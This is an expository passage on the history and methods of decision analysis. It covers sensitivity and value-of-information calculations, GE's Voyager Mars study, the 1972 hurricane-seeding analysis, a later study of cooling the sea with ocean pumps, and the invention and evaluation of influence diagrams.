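In the deterministic phase, the analyst builds a model that calculates a result, such as profit, as if every quantity were known. Suppose a company expects to sell to 20% of a market of one million buyers, at a margin of $50 a unit, after spending $9 million on the launch. Its profit is

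$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.20 \times \$50 - \$9 \text{ million} = \$1 \text{ million}.$$

The analyst then performs a sensitivity analysis, moving one quantity at a time to a pessimistic and an optimistic value:

| Quantity | Pessimistic, base and optimistic values | Profit at the pessimistic value | Profit at the optimistic value | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 12%, 20%, 30% | −$3.0 million | $6.0 million | $9.0 million |
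| Market size | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 million | −$1.0 million | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Margin per unit | $45, $50, $55 | $0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Launch cost | $9.5, $9.0, $8.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |

Analysts draw these swings as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, and call the picture a tornado diagram. The client receives the model and the ranking. Only the market share and the market size can turn the profit into a loss on their own, so the analyst can save the long interviews for those and fix the other two quantities at their base values. But changing one quantity at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A low margin alone brings the profit down to zero, but with a low margin and a small market together, the company loses $1.8 million.

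The probabilistic phase assigns probabilities to the quantities that matter. Say the sales manager gives the base values of share and market size a 50% chance each and the extreme values 25% each, and considers the two independent. Profit then ranges from −$4.2 million to $9 million, with an average of $1.25 million and a 37.5% chance of a loss. For a company with a risk tolerance of $20 million, the launch has a certainty equivalent of about $0.95 million. The client now has a distribution of profit for each alternative and knows that launching is the best act on present information.

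In the informational phase, the analyst estimates the value of further information with the same kind of calculation Raiffa and Schlaifer used. If the company cares only about expected money, a perfect forecast of market share is worth $750,000 and a perfect forecast of market size $200,000. A perfect forecast of the margin is worth nothing, because launching would still make money on average at $45 a unit. These figures are upper limits on what the client should pay for research. A $300,000 survey of market size is too expensive however accurate it is, but a study of market share at the same price might be worth buying.

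If the client buys the study, the analyst adds its results to the model and repeats the analysis. McNamee and Celona recommend starting with a simple model and using sensitivity analysis to find where it needs more detail. In their experience, one or two rounds almost always make the real problem clear.

### Fourteen ways to go to Mars

General Electric used decision analysis in 1966 and 1967 to plan Voyager, NASA's programme of robotic missions to Mars. (NASA later reused the name for its probes to the outer planets.) General Electric wrote *Application of Redundancy Study* (1967) for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which needed to choose a first mission and a strategy for choosing later ones. *Decision Analysis of the Voyager Mars Project* (1968), a summary by Lee Hargrave of General Electric, calls the analysis the first known application of the discipline to a space project. Howard and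 Matheson reprint a paper about the analysis by Matheson and W. J. Roths.

The engineers considered 14 configurations of rockets, spacecraft and landing capsules. The simplest was a fly-by that would drop a small probe not designed to survive, and the most ambitious combined orbiters with large landers. The engineers paired four possible results for the orbiter with 14 for the capsule, which gave 56 outcomes. After each outcome, the decision tree branched again into the configurations available at the next launch opportunity, so the first mission was both an act and an experiment, like a wildcatter's exploratory well.

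They first built a small pilot version with simple models of cost, probability and value, and then a full-scale one. To measure value, they divided the programme's possible benefits into categories such as biology, planetary science, equipment for crewed flight, and American and world opinion. To calculate probabilities, they traced each mission through the stages at which it could succeed or fail. A computer program then generated the tree.

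Each policy, meaning a first configuration and a rule for what to fly after each outcome, had an expected cost and an expected value. The engineers looked for policies that no alternative beat on both. In an invented example, policy A costs $1.0 billion and yields 1.5 units of value, policy B costs $1.5 billion and yields 1.4, and policy C costs $2.0 billion and yields 2.8. Nobody should choose B, because A costs less and yields more. C is better than A only if a unit of value is worth more than about $0.77 billion.

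The engineers also reran their models with different inputs. They put all the value on a single category, varied the reliability of the Saturn V rocket, discounted future costs and benefits, and allowed for aversion to risk. They varied discounting and risk aversion both separately and together, since varying them together can reveal combined effects that separate tests miss. For two configurations, they recalculated the chances of success as if their assumptions about landing conditions were certain. Comparing those chances with the original ones is a first step towards estimating the value of sending an earlier probe to measure the conditions.

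A report dated 28 July 1967 gave the laboratory a technique for choosing configurations and a recommended sequence of missions. Within weeks, Congress cut nearly half a billion dollars from NASA's budget request. Legislators were angry about what the investigation of a fatal Apollo fire had revealed and worried about the cost of the war in Indochina. *A Robotic and Piloted Planetary Exploration Program for the 1970s* (2022) lists Voyager among the main projects affected, and the missions never flew. The analysis could be correct within its small world, but its 56 outcomes described only what an orbiter and a capsule might achieve and left out cancellation, the event that mattered most.

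### Good decisions and good outcomes

Howard's school judges a decision separately from its outcome. McNamee and Celona define a good outcome as one we want, and a good decision as one that makes good outcomes as likely as possible. *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Abbas, 2015) still treats the distinction as a central theme. If the company in the example launches its product and loses money, its decision may still have been good. Driving drunk is a bad decision even if the driver gets home safely. McNamee and Celona therefore consider it as illogical to punish a manager for a good decision that turned out badly as to reward one for a bad decision that turned out well.

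The distinction is sound, and it protects people who take reasonable risks. But it also makes decision analysis hard to test, because no single failure counts against it. Luck averages out, but it may take a great many decisions. Suppose one company's decisions turn out well 60% of the time and another's 50% of the time. If each makes 20 decisions, the second will do at least as well as the first nearly a third of the time. A researcher would need almost 400 decisions from each company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

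Companies can record their managers' probabilities and check their calibration, which makes bad luck harder to use as an excuse. This tests the forecasts but not the choice of alternatives.

Another approach is to rate a decision before its outcome is known. McNamee and Celona's criteria are an appropriate frame, creative and feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values, correct reasoning and commitment to action. The rating is useful because the company can still supply what is missing. But it is nearly circular to use such ratings as evidence for decision analysis, since a decision earns a high rating largely by following the method.

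### The firms and their sponsors

In 1980 Spetzler brought the remaining leaders of SRI's group into a new company, the Strategic Decisions Group. Smith and von Winterfeldt say he founded it with Howard, Matheson and others. Applied Decision Analysis was another spin-off, and former students of the leading analysts at Stanford and Harvard started more firms. Oil, gas and drug companies became important users. *Perspective on Decision Analysis Applications* (Keefer, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2012) lists applications at Amgen, ICI Pharmaceuticals, Du Pont and Eastman Kodak, among others. Much of the consulting is hard for outsiders to assess. Howard and Matheson said that corporate strategy cases were underrepresented in their collection because they were proprietary, and that they had to disguise the ones they included.

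The US military paid for research and training as well. In the 1970s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored an Advanced Decision Technology Program, which the Office of Naval Research monitored. The participants included SRI, Stanford, the Oregon Research Institute and Decisions and Designs, a contractor in Virginia. At Decisions and Designs, Barclay and colleagues wrote their 1977 handbook for officers and their staffs. Two of Barclay's colleagues, Cameron Peterson and Lawrence Phillips, had earlier run experiments on how people revise probabilities.

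The handbook teaches the method through military examples and ends with a long dialogue in which an analyst and a task force commander work through the commander's options, the value of each outcome and the probabilities, then calculate how much an intelligence source would be worth to him. The preface, a contractor's description of its sponsor's programme, reports a "dramatic burgeoning" of interest among defence agencies since 1970 and says that many had found decision analysis a way to make better and more defensible decisions. A written model can also make a decision easier to defend without improving it, because the commander can use the model to show an inquiry that he considered the alternatives.

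Government work raised the question of whose preferences an analyst should use. In a 1980 paper, Howard imagined offering a man $1,000 to take a pill that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing him. The smallest payment the man would accept shows how he values small risks to his life. Howard insisted that only the person at risk, or an agent they have chosen, may ethically use such a figure. He also held that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent. A company that risks its shareholders' money can usually claim such consent more easily than a government whose decision may put citizens' lives at risk.

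### How widely the method spread

The published record shows steady academic interest but limited use in companies. Smith and von Winterfeldt report that *Management Science* published 590 papers on decision analysis between 1954 and 2003, or 12% of its total. The number rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, which they attribute partly to research moving elsewhere. A search for articles published from 1994 to 1998 found 811 in 369 journals, and over 60% of the articles were in medical journals. Keefer and colleagues found that operations research and related journals published reports of applications at a higher rate in 1990–2001 than in 1970–1989.

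These counts do not measure how many decisions companies analyse. Consultants cannot publish much of their work, and academics have more reason to write about a success than about a client who ignored the advice. McNamee and Celona wrote that the number of companies using decision analysis had grown rapidly, but their publisher, SmartOrg, sells decision analysis software. In 2004, Smith and von Winterfeldt judged that the use of decision analysis was "not yet widespread in corporations".

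Cabantous and Gond studied archives and interviewed 32 decision analysts to find out why the method had been only a "half-success". They argue that a theory spreads when its supporters recruit allies and build tools that different groups can use. Business and engineering schools were good places to start, because their students were not already committed to frequency statistics. Managers also had to make many decisions without sample data. They could draw a decision tree that was consistent with the theory without learning its axioms. Consulting firms and student internships then gave academics and companies reasons to keep working together.

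In the same history, Cabantous and Gond suggest why the movement stalled. Consultants often left after a short project, before their methods had become part of the company's routine. Some teachers made the subject too dry, and the leaders may have been too reluctant to compromise. In 1992 Howard published an article that divided advocates of competing methods into "heathens, heretics, and cults" and called his own approach the "old-time religion". Some practitioners thought the field's professional society was too academic and formed a separate group that academics and consultants could attend only by invitation.

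This explanation fits the events but is incomplete. Cabantous and Gond follow a tradition in sociology that explains a theory's success by what its supporters do, not by whether it is true. They interviewed analysts rather than clients who had given the method up, so they cannot tell whether those clients left because it did not help them. They also report that analysts have difficulty explaining why energy and drug companies adopted the method when others did not. A plausible reason is that these companies make large bets in stages, drilling a well or running a clinical trial before deciding whether to continue. Decision trees were designed for such problems, and the companies can check their probabilities against the success rates of past wells and trials.

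### Whether it improves results

The people who describe the benefits of decision analysis at the companies that adopted it most enthusiastically usually have an interest in those benefits. Larry Neal of Chevron and Spetzler, whose firm sells the method, wrote a favourable account of Chevron's company-wide programme for *Harvard Business Review* in 2015. General Motors was another prominent user, but its enthusiasm apparently did not last, since Keefer and colleagues list a 2002 conference talk called "Marketing of DA at GM: Rise and fall".

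To put a dollar figure on the gain, a company has to know what it would have earned without the analysis. An analyst can estimate the gain by comparing the expected value of the chosen plan with that of the managers' original plan. In the launch problem from Harvard, adding a regional launch raised the expected value from $0.2 million to $0.5 million, so the analyst could claim a gain of $0.3 million. But both expected values come from the analyst's model, and neither is money the company has received.

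When people choose the plan with the highest estimate, they also tend to overestimate its value. If three plans are each worth $10 million, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of $5 million, the highest estimate will average about $14 million.

Smith and von Winterfeldt consider it harder to determine whether the models lead to better decisions than whether decision makers find the models helpful. Their evidence that companies benefit comes from the experience of consulting firms and their clients, not from a controlled comparison of outcomes. Such a comparison would require randomly assigning similar decisions to teams with and without an analyst, then following the results for years.

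Experiments support parts of the method, such as having a computer combine people's likelihood ratios and giving assessors feedback on their ranges. These results are good reasons to use the techniques, but they do not show that hiring a decision analyst makes a company more money. A company could have excellent probabilities and still lose their benefit by analysing the wrong alternatives.

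## The 1972 analysis of seeding hurricanes

On 16 June 1972, *Science* published *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*, one of the best-known decision analyses of a government policy. Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North considered whether the US government should drop silver iodide into hurricanes threatening the coast to try to weaken them. Howard and Matheson later reprinted the article in their collection of readings.

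### Project Stormfury

In 1962 the US Navy and the Department of Commerce set up Project Stormfury to test whether seeding clouds with silver iodide could weaken a hurricane's strongest winds. These winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the calm eye. The project's scientists believed that these clouds held supercooled water, which stays liquid below its normal freezing point. Silver iodide crystals would make it freeze, releasing heat. According to NOAA, the federal agency for weather and oceans, they expected this to strengthen the rising air outside the eyewall, so that a new eyewall would form farther from the centre. The strongest winds would then slow down, as a spinning skater does when she stretches out her arms.

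Project Stormfury's most impressive results came from Hurricane Debbie in August 1969. On 18 August five Navy jets flew in about two hours apart and dropped a total of 1,040 canisters of silver iodide just outside the strongest winds. The maximum wind speed fell by 31% that day and by 15% on 20 August, when the project seeded the storm again. The U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), the project's annual report for 1969, says that the data strongly suggest success but calls the effect unproven, because hurricanes sometimes change by that much on their own.

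Debbie was far out at sea when crews seeded it, as the project's rules required. They could seed a hurricane only if its centre had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated area in the next 24 hours. A storm seeded that far out would have returned to its natural state before it reached land. Researchers also needed the distance to measure the short-term effect of seeding, because they could not have isolated it from the large changes a hurricane goes through when it crosses a coast. But the rule prevented crews from protecting a town, because they would have had to seed a storm on its way there.

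### From wind to damage

To put a money value on weaker winds, Howard, Matheson and North fitted a curve relating the damage from US hurricanes to their maximum sustained wind speed $w$. The meteorologist William Gray reproduced it the next year in a proposal to weaken hurricanes with carbon dust instead. According to Gray (1973), in *Feasibility of Beneficial Hurricane Modification by Carbon Dust Seeding*, the curve has the form

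$$\text{damage} \propto w^{4.36}.$$

On this curve, a storm with winds 15% weaker does about half as much damage, and one with winds 31% weaker does a fifth as much. If the winds are 15% stronger, damage rises by 84%. Even a modest reduction in wind speed could therefore save a lot of money. Gray cites the 1972 article for an average of about $500 million in US hurricane damage a year, and estimates that a single severe storm, such as Betsy in 1965 or Camille in 1969, caused about $1.5 billion in damage.

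The exponent mattered a great deal and was open to dispute. Gray mentions that Jelesnianski and Taylor, who studied only the storm surge (the sea water that a hurricane drives ashore), found that its height rose more nearly in proportion to wind speed. If damage were also proportional to wind speed, a 15% reduction in wind would reduce damage by only 15%. Gray thought that total damage, which also includes direct wind damage and flooding from rain, rose much faster than that.

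### Debbie as evidence

Howard, Matheson and North considered three hypotheses: that seeding weakens a hurricane on average, has no effect, or strengthens it. They assigned each a probability and asked how the two results from Hurricane Debbie should change those probabilities.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Its probabilities, wind changes and dollar amounts are invented for illustration, except for the exponent of 4.36 and the two results from Debbie. Suppose that the winds of an unseeded hurricane change by zero on average over the relevant period, but with a bell-shaped spread whose standard deviation is 15 percentage points. If seeding helps, the average change is −20%, and if it harms, +10%, with the same spread in both cases. For an observed change of $x$ percent, the likelihood ratio of "helps" to "no effect" is

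$$\exp\left(\frac{x^2-(x+20)^2}{2\times 15^2}\right).$$

The ratio is about 6.5 for Debbie's 31% fall and 1.6 for the 15% fall. If the two days are independent evidence, the combined ratio is about 10. Someone who had thought seeding was eight times as likely to do nothing as to help would now think it slightly more likely to help than to do nothing.

The table shows the results for a hurricane that would do $200 million of damage if its winds stayed the same:

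| Hypothesis | Probability before Debbie | Probability after Debbie | Expected damage if seeded | Chance that winds rise after seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding helps | 10% | 55.5% | $96 million | 9% |
| No effect | 80% | 44% | $234 million | 50% |
| Seeding harms | 10% | 0.5% | $345 million | 75% |

The unseeded storm has an expected damage of $234 million rather than $200 million because a rise in wind speed adds more damage than an equal fall removes.

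Before the data from Hurricane Debbie, the expected damage with seeding is $231 million, hardly less than without it. Two days of data from Debbie reduce that figure to $157 million, which is $76 million less than without seeding. The cost of aircraft and silver iodide would reduce this saving only a little, so the case for seeding is now strong.

The strength of that case depends on treating the two days as independent. Both results came from Hurricane Debbie, two days apart, and something peculiar to that storm could have affected both. Edwards's computer had the same problem with two newspapers that repeated one informant. If the second day adds no evidence to the first, the probability that seeding helps is 44% instead of 55.5%.

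### The responsibility cost

In a calculation of expected damage, a dollar of loss counts the same whether or not anyone seeded the storm, but a government may weigh the two cases differently. People may blame officials if a hurricane's winds rise after seeding, even if the seeding had no effect, whereas they will call the damage from an unseeded hurricane a natural disaster. Howard, Matheson and North therefore added a "government responsibility" cost for cases in which a seeded storm gets worse.

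In the example, a seeded storm has a 27% chance of strengthening. In about four out of five such cases, seeding has no effect and the storm would have strengthened anyway. If the government treats the blame for a strengthened storm as equivalent to another $100 million of damage, the expected cost of seeding rises by $27 million and its advantage falls from $76 million to $49 million. The blame would have to count as about $277 million of damage before the government should leave the storm alone. With the probabilities from before Debbie, $6 million would have been enough.

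The charge reduced the advantage of seeding in the 1972 analysis too. Whether the analysis should include it is a question about values. A family who lose their house are no better off if the storm was left unseeded, so a government that uses the charge accepts more expected damage to its citizens in return for less expected blame, which can look like officials protecting themselves.

But the charge can also represent real objections to seeding. Seeding may harm people whom the hurricane would otherwise have spared. If a hurricane forecast to hit New Orleans turns towards Houston or the Mexican port of Tampico after seeding, nobody may ever know whether the seeding moved it. Residents there never gave the consent that Howard later required for imposing a large risk. Farmers may also lose rain they depend on. Lawsuits also cost the government money, though damages paid to a victim are a transfer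 rather than an additional loss to society.

The strongest reason to include the charge is that it makes officials' reluctance visible. An agency that opposes seeding can be asked how much extra damage it would accept to avoid blame, and the public can judge whether that amount is reasonable.

### What another experiment could be worth

The responsibility cost also affects how much the government should pay for further experiments. Suppose that, before the hurricane arrives, the government could learn for certain which of the three hypotheses is true. If it counts only damage, this knowledge is worth about $0.5 million. The knowledge would change the decision only if seeding turned out to be harmful, which has a probability of 0.5% after Debbie.

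With the $100 million charge, the same knowledge is worth about $23 million. The government would also want to avoid seeding when it has no effect, since seeding would still expose it to blame. A cautious government therefore has more reason to pay for experiments than one that cares only about expected damage.

Such experiments were hard to arrange. Only two storms met the project's rules in 1969, and the other, Inga, was too weak and poorly formed to be worth seeding. No storm qualified the next year, according to the U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY Annual Report, 1970*. In September 1971 crews seeded rain clouds 70 to 100 miles from the centre of Hurricane Ginger. Resources' *Hurricane Modification* quotes the project's director, R. Cecil Gentry, as saying that the clouds and the storm's structure had changed. Again, a comparison with unseeded storms was needed to tell whether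 seeding had caused the changes.

Some officials thought experimenters were already spending too much on such comparisons. Myron Tribus, an assistant secretary of commerce, noted that cloud-seeding researchers often flew about half their missions without seeding so they could compare randomly chosen seeded and unseeded clouds. In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, he accepted that the method was valid but objected to using it regardless of cost, and he recommended decision analysis, which also takes costs into account. But updating on Debbie's results required a distribution of wind changes in unseeded storms, which researchers obtain by observing such storms.

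### The conclusion and the letters

Klima, Morgan and colleagues, in *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (2011), summarise the 1972 article as concluding that hurricane seeding was a "complex decision" with "uncertain consequences" and would impose a "great responsibility" on policy makers.

Officials still bore that responsibility if they kept the rule against seeding near land. In a decision tree, leaving the storm alone is a branch with its own expected loss. In the example, a government that refuses to seed accepts an expected $76 million of additional damage, although nobody could ever identify the houses that seeding would have saved.

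The article started an argument in *Science*. On 23 February 1973, the journal printed letters from Bernard Power and Robert Kates, with a reply by Howard, Matheson and North, as *Seeding Hurricanes* (1973). A letter from Sundqvist followed. The statisticians William Fairley and Frederick Mosteller reprinted the article and the correspondence in their 1977 book *Statistics and Public Policy*.

### What unseeded hurricanes showed

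The government never adopted seeding to protect the coast. Stormfury ended in 1983, after crews had tried to modify four hurricanes on eight days. According to NOAA, winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of those days.

By then researchers had a better explanation for these falls. A hurricane can form a second eyewall around the first without seeding. The outer ring contracts and chokes off the inner one, and the storm weakens for a time. NOAA's *Hurricane Modification?* reports that the agency's Miami laboratory found this happened often in unseeded hurricanes, which cast doubt on the apparently successful seedings. A scientist who had flown reconnaissance over the Pacific for the Navy told Gizmodo that he had recognised the pattern, because the hurricanes Stormfury seeded behaved just like the unseeded ones he had seen on radar.

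The physical theory also failed. Observations in the 1980s showed that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for silver iodide to have much effect, because the air in them rises more slowly than in a severe thunderstorm over land. In *Project Stormfury*, a NOAA review of the experiments, Weickmann had questioned the theory because features of mature hurricanes did not fit its picture of a storm driven by convection. According to Inside Climate News' *Can Hurricanes Be Tamed?*, the hurricane researcher Hugh Willoughby wrote the paper that ended the project.

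Support for weather modification in general was fading. Changnon and Lambright, in *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy*, estimate that the US government had spent $300 million on such research since 1960 and report that annual funding halved after 1978.

### Was it a good analysis?

Howard's school judges a decision separately from its outcome, so the failure of seeding does not by itself count against the 1972 analysis. Howard, Matheson and North did not have the observations made in the 1980s, and they said they were uncertain whether seeding worked. One of their three hypotheses was that it had no effect.

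A critic can still ask whether they used the available evidence well, and the crucial evidence was about unseeded storms. Suppose that the standard deviation of natural changes in wind speed is 25 percentage points instead of the 15 used in the example. Debbie's two results are then much less surprising if seeding has no effect, and the combined likelihood ratio drops from about 10 to 2.3:

| | Natural spread of 15 points | Natural spread of 25 points |
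|---|---|---|
| Probability that seeding helps, after Debbie | 55.5% | 21% |
| Expected saving from seeding | $76 million | $30 million |
| Saving after the $100 million responsibility charge | $49 million | −$14 million |

With the wider spread, the government should not seed the storm. Both columns use the same prior, damage curve and charge, so the recommendation depends on how much unseeded hurricanes vary.

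The project's 1969 report had warned that natural changes were sometimes as large as the effect expected from seeding. A good analyst in 1972 therefore had reason to test a wider spread, or to put probabilities on several spreads, but would have had less reason to anticipate the cycle in which a second eyewall replaces the first. That cycle was especially misleading because it looked just like the predicted effect of seeding. If the falls in Debbie's wind speed were as probable without seeding as with it, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability that seeding helps would return to 10%.

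The three hypotheses were also a small world in Savage's sense. They described how winds might respond to seeding, but did not separately cover whether the clouds held enough supercooled water for the theory to work. Aircraft could have measured the water without seeding, and so without any risk of blame for a strengthened storm. Splitting the theory into its physical steps would have shown the value of such measurements. If a measurement had shown too little water, an analyst would have given most of the probability to "no effect", and even a small responsibility charge would then have ruled out seeding.

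### Cooling the sea instead

Klima and colleagues returned to the question in 2011, after the Department of Homeland Security began to fund new research on weakening hurricanes. The proposed method used an array of wave-driven floating pumps to bring cold water to the surface. A hurricane draws its energy from warm water, so cooling the sea under the eyewall should slow its winds. In their model, a strong storm that spends two hours over water cooled by 1°C loses about 15% of its wind speed, which would halve the damage according to the 1972 curve.

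The 1972 analysis had assigned probabilities to whether seeding worked at all, whereas Klima and colleagues assumed that the pumps would work as their designers hoped and asked whether they would be worth the money. They also compared the pumps with storm shutters and stronger roofs, which cannot make a hurricane worse.

They imagined a storm like Hurricane Andrew, which devastated part of southern Florida in 1992, 48 hours before a forecast landfall near Miami. From records of Atlantic hurricanes between 1953 and 2004, they estimated how such a storm's direction, forward speed and wind speed might change. Three possibilities for each gave 27 tracks, and a computer model used by the federal emergency agency calculated the wind damage along each one. The costs were large:

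| Measure | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Pumps off Miami for the whole season | $0.9–1.5 billion a year |
| Pumps laid in front of one approaching storm | $400–700 million per storm |
| Shutters on all unprotected homes in Florida | $1.4–1.8 billion a year |
| Shutters on all unprotected homes in Georgia | $0.7–0.9 billion a year |

For this intense, fast-moving storm, seasonal pumps had the lowest expected cost. Using every method of strengthening buildings reduced damage by nearly as much and left a narrower range of possible costs, so a risk-averse government might prefer it. There was a 21% chance that the storm would turn back into the Atlantic even after the pumps had weakened it. Either measure would then cost more than doing nothing.

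Klima and colleagues then considered the possibility that the pumps might fail. If seasonal pumps have more than a 30% chance of failing, and strengthened buildings have none, shutters on all homes and businesses become the better choice. Above 60%, shutters on homes alone are best. Failure includes political failure, since officials might hesitate to deploy the pumps for a severe storm after several expensive deployments for storms that missed Miami. Shutters, once installed, can last for 30 years. To choose between pumps and shutters, a reader only has to judge whether the pumps' chance of failing is above or below 30%.

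The analysis uses a small world that includes only wind damage. Leaving out the storm surge was reasonable for this storm because the seabed off Miami is steep and most people there live above the surge's reach. Farther north, or in a larger storm, water could do as much damage as wind or more. A follow-up analysis, Klima (2011), added the surge.

Natural variation was again larger than the effect of the intervention. Some modelled storms could strengthen despite the pumps, so the government would risk the same blame as with silver iodide. Klima and colleagues warned that a court might no longer regard a modified hurricane as an "act of God", and that the law on such claims was largely unexplored. In their model the pumps changed a storm's wind speed but not its path. Klima (2012) found, however, that Florida residents expected modification to change a storm's path and doubted that it would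 be effective. A government that used the pumps could therefore expect blame from any town the storm hit, even if its scientists were sure the pumps had not changed the storm's path.

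## Influence diagrams: the decision problem as a graph

The choice between seeding a hurricane and leaving it alone fits on a small decision tree, but SRI's analysts soon faced a government problem that did not. In 1973 they were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of information that the Defense Intelligence Agency collected. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that events in the region could unfold in too many ways for a conventional tree, and that they first used influence diagrams there.

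### Two troubles with trees

Every path through a decision tree, from the root to a tip, is one complete scenario. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties give 1,024 paths, and twenty give 1,048,576. *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) gives the example of a problem with fifty variables, which nobody could represent this way because the tree would have about a thousand trillion paths.

Analysts could sometimes shrink a tree by merging branches that continue identically, which they called coalescence. If next year's sales depend on this year's sales but not on how the company reached them, all paths to the same figure can share one continuation. To find these branches, the analyst has to know which quantities depend on which, and a tree does not show that.

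The other trouble with a tree is that it follows the order in which the decision maker learns things. In the launch problem from Harvard, the manager sees the test result before she learns what the market is like, so the tree needs the probability of a good market given each result (73% and 14%). But she knows only that a good market has a 40% chance and that the test is right 80% of the time. Analysts therefore drew a second tree, which Howard called nature's tree, in the order that suited the assessment, and used Bayes' rule to convert its probabilities into the ones the first tree needed.

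### The SRI project and who deserves the credit

In June 1974 SRI began a $155,000 contract with DARPA to design computer aids for decision making. James Matheson led the project, and Allen Miller was the project scientist. In *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, Miller (1974) reports that the group had reviewed more than fifty of SRI's past analyses, and that the analysts had found it hardest to structure problems and evaluate complex models. Existing decision-tree programs also left users to work out the probabilities themselves. The group counted 18 ways in which just three uncertain quantities can be statistically related.

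The report cites Miller's internal memorandum of October 1974, "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams". As its title suggests, the group first wanted the diagrams in order to get smaller trees that required fewer probabilities. They then found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. SRI's final report to DARPA, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, followed in 1976.

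Most readers know the idea from *Influence Diagrams*, which Howard and Matheson copyrighted in 1981. Horvitz (2005) writes in *From the Guest Editor* that people had to hunt for this technical report until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005. He credits Howard, Matheson and "colleagues on their team". Howard and Matheson wrote a retrospective for the same issue, and the next year they published a *Comment* with Miller, Miley Merkhofer and Warner North. The retrospective lists Howard first on the 1976 report, while the *Comment* lists Miller first. It seems that a team at SRI, with Miller prominent in it, invented the diagrams between 1973 and 1976, and that Howard and Matheson wrote the definitions that others adopted.

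### Nodes, arrows and missing arrows

An influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Boxes represent decisions, and circles, called chance nodes, represent uncertain quantities. Later authors usually draw the decision maker's utility or profit as a diamond, called the value node.

What an arrow means depends on where it ends:

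| Arrow into | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A chance node | The analyst states this quantity's probabilities separately for each value of the node at the arrow's tail |
| A decision node | The decision maker knows the value at the tail when she chooses |
| The value node | Utility depends on the value at the tail |

Howard and Matheson stressed that people can fill in a diagram at three levels. An executive might say only that sales depend on price. Someone else can then specify the form of the dependence, and a third person can supply the numbers.

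The missing arrows carry most of the information. If $D$ is the set of nodes with arrows into a chance node $x$, and $N$ is the set of all the nodes that cannot be reached from $x$ by following arrows, then

$$P(x \mid N) = P(x \mid D).$$

Once the analyst knows the values in $D$, the rest of $N$ tells her nothing more about $x$. An arrow between two chance nodes means only that one quantity may depend on the other, so she can add one without making a false claim, as long as it creates no loop. However, she then no longer records an independence that would have saved work. Adding an arrow into a decision changes what the decision maker knows, and therefore changes the problem.

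An influence diagram can greatly reduce the number of probabilities an analyst has to assess. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no quantities form a chain, each depending only on the one before. The analyst needs one probability for the first and two for each of the others, 39 in all, although a tree of the same quantities has more than a million paths. If every quantity depended on all the earlier ones, the diagram would not reduce the number, and she would need 1,048,575 probabilities.

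Howard and Matheson added two conditions for a single decision maker. The diagram must put her decisions in a definite order, and at each decision she must know her earlier decisions and everything she knew when she made them. The second condition is called no-forgetting.

### Solving the launch problem

Suppose the manager has already arranged a free test market. Her diagram has four nodes: Market, Result, Launch and Profit. An arrow runs from Market to Result, because the chance of a favourable result depends on the market. Another runs from Result to Launch, because she sees the result before choosing. Arrows also run from Market and Launch to Profit. There is no arrow from Market to Launch, because she has to decide without knowing what the market is like.

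The nodes hold the numbers as she knows them. Market holds the 40%, Result holds the 80% accuracy, and Profit holds a gain of $5 million, a loss of $3 million, and zero for staying out.

At first, an analyst who wanted the answer had to turn the diagram into a tree. Scott Olmsted's 1983 thesis at Stanford and Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) showed how to solve it directly, by removing one node at a time until only the value is left. Shachter's algorithm uses four operations:

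- Delete a barren node, a chance or decision node with no arrows leading out of it, since it cannot affect the value.
- Reverse an arrow between two chance nodes by Bayes' rule.
- Remove a chance node whose only arrow leads to the value node, by averaging over it.
- Remove a decision node by choosing the best act, once the value depends on nothing else except what the decision maker knows at that point.

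Reversal takes the most explaining. To reverse an arrow from $A$ to $B$, the analyst first gives each node the other's incoming arrows, so that both rest on the same information $C$. She then calculates

$$P(b \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\,P(b \mid a, c), \qquad P(a \mid b, c) = \frac{P(a \mid c)\,P(b \mid a, c)}{P(b \mid c)}.$$

She may not do this if another route along the arrows leads from $A$ to $B$, because the reversed arrow would then close a loop.

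In the launch diagram, Market cannot go first because it has an arrow into Result. Launch cannot go first either, because Profit still depends on Market, which the manager does not know. The analyst therefore starts with a reversal:

| Step | Operation | Result, in millions of dollars where relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse the arrow from Market to Result | Favourable result 44%; good market 73% after a favourable result, 14% after an unfavourable one |
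| 2 | Average over Market | Launching is worth 2.82 after a favourable result and −1.86 after an unfavourable one; staying out is worth 0 |
| 3 | Choose the best act at Launch | 2.82 after a favourable result, 0 after an unfavourable one |
| 4 | Average over Result | 0.44 × 2.82 + 0.56 × 0 = 1.24 |

This is the $1.24 million that the tree gave, and the arithmetic is the same, but a computer can now do the reversal that the analyst once did by hand on nature's tree. *Influence Diagrams, their Evaluation and their Applications* (Witte, Lucchese and Vinkhuijzen, 2015) notes that Shachter proved that some sequence of these operations always reduces a single decision maker's diagram to its value node without changing the best expected utility.

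The order in which variables are removed affects the amount of calculation but not the answer. Shenoy gives the example of a doctor who sees a symptom and must decide whether to treat. The disease causes a pathological state, which causes the symptom, so the chance nodes form a chain. If she removes the disease first and then the state, she never needs a direct arrow between disease and symptom. If she starts with the state, she has to add one, and her tables grow. Finding the best policy, which is to treat only patients with the symptom, takes 49 arithmetical operations with the better sequence and 59 with an efficient decision tree. That saving hardly matters for three uncertainties, but in the chain of twenty a good sequence lets her work with a few numbers at a time instead of listing a million scenarios.

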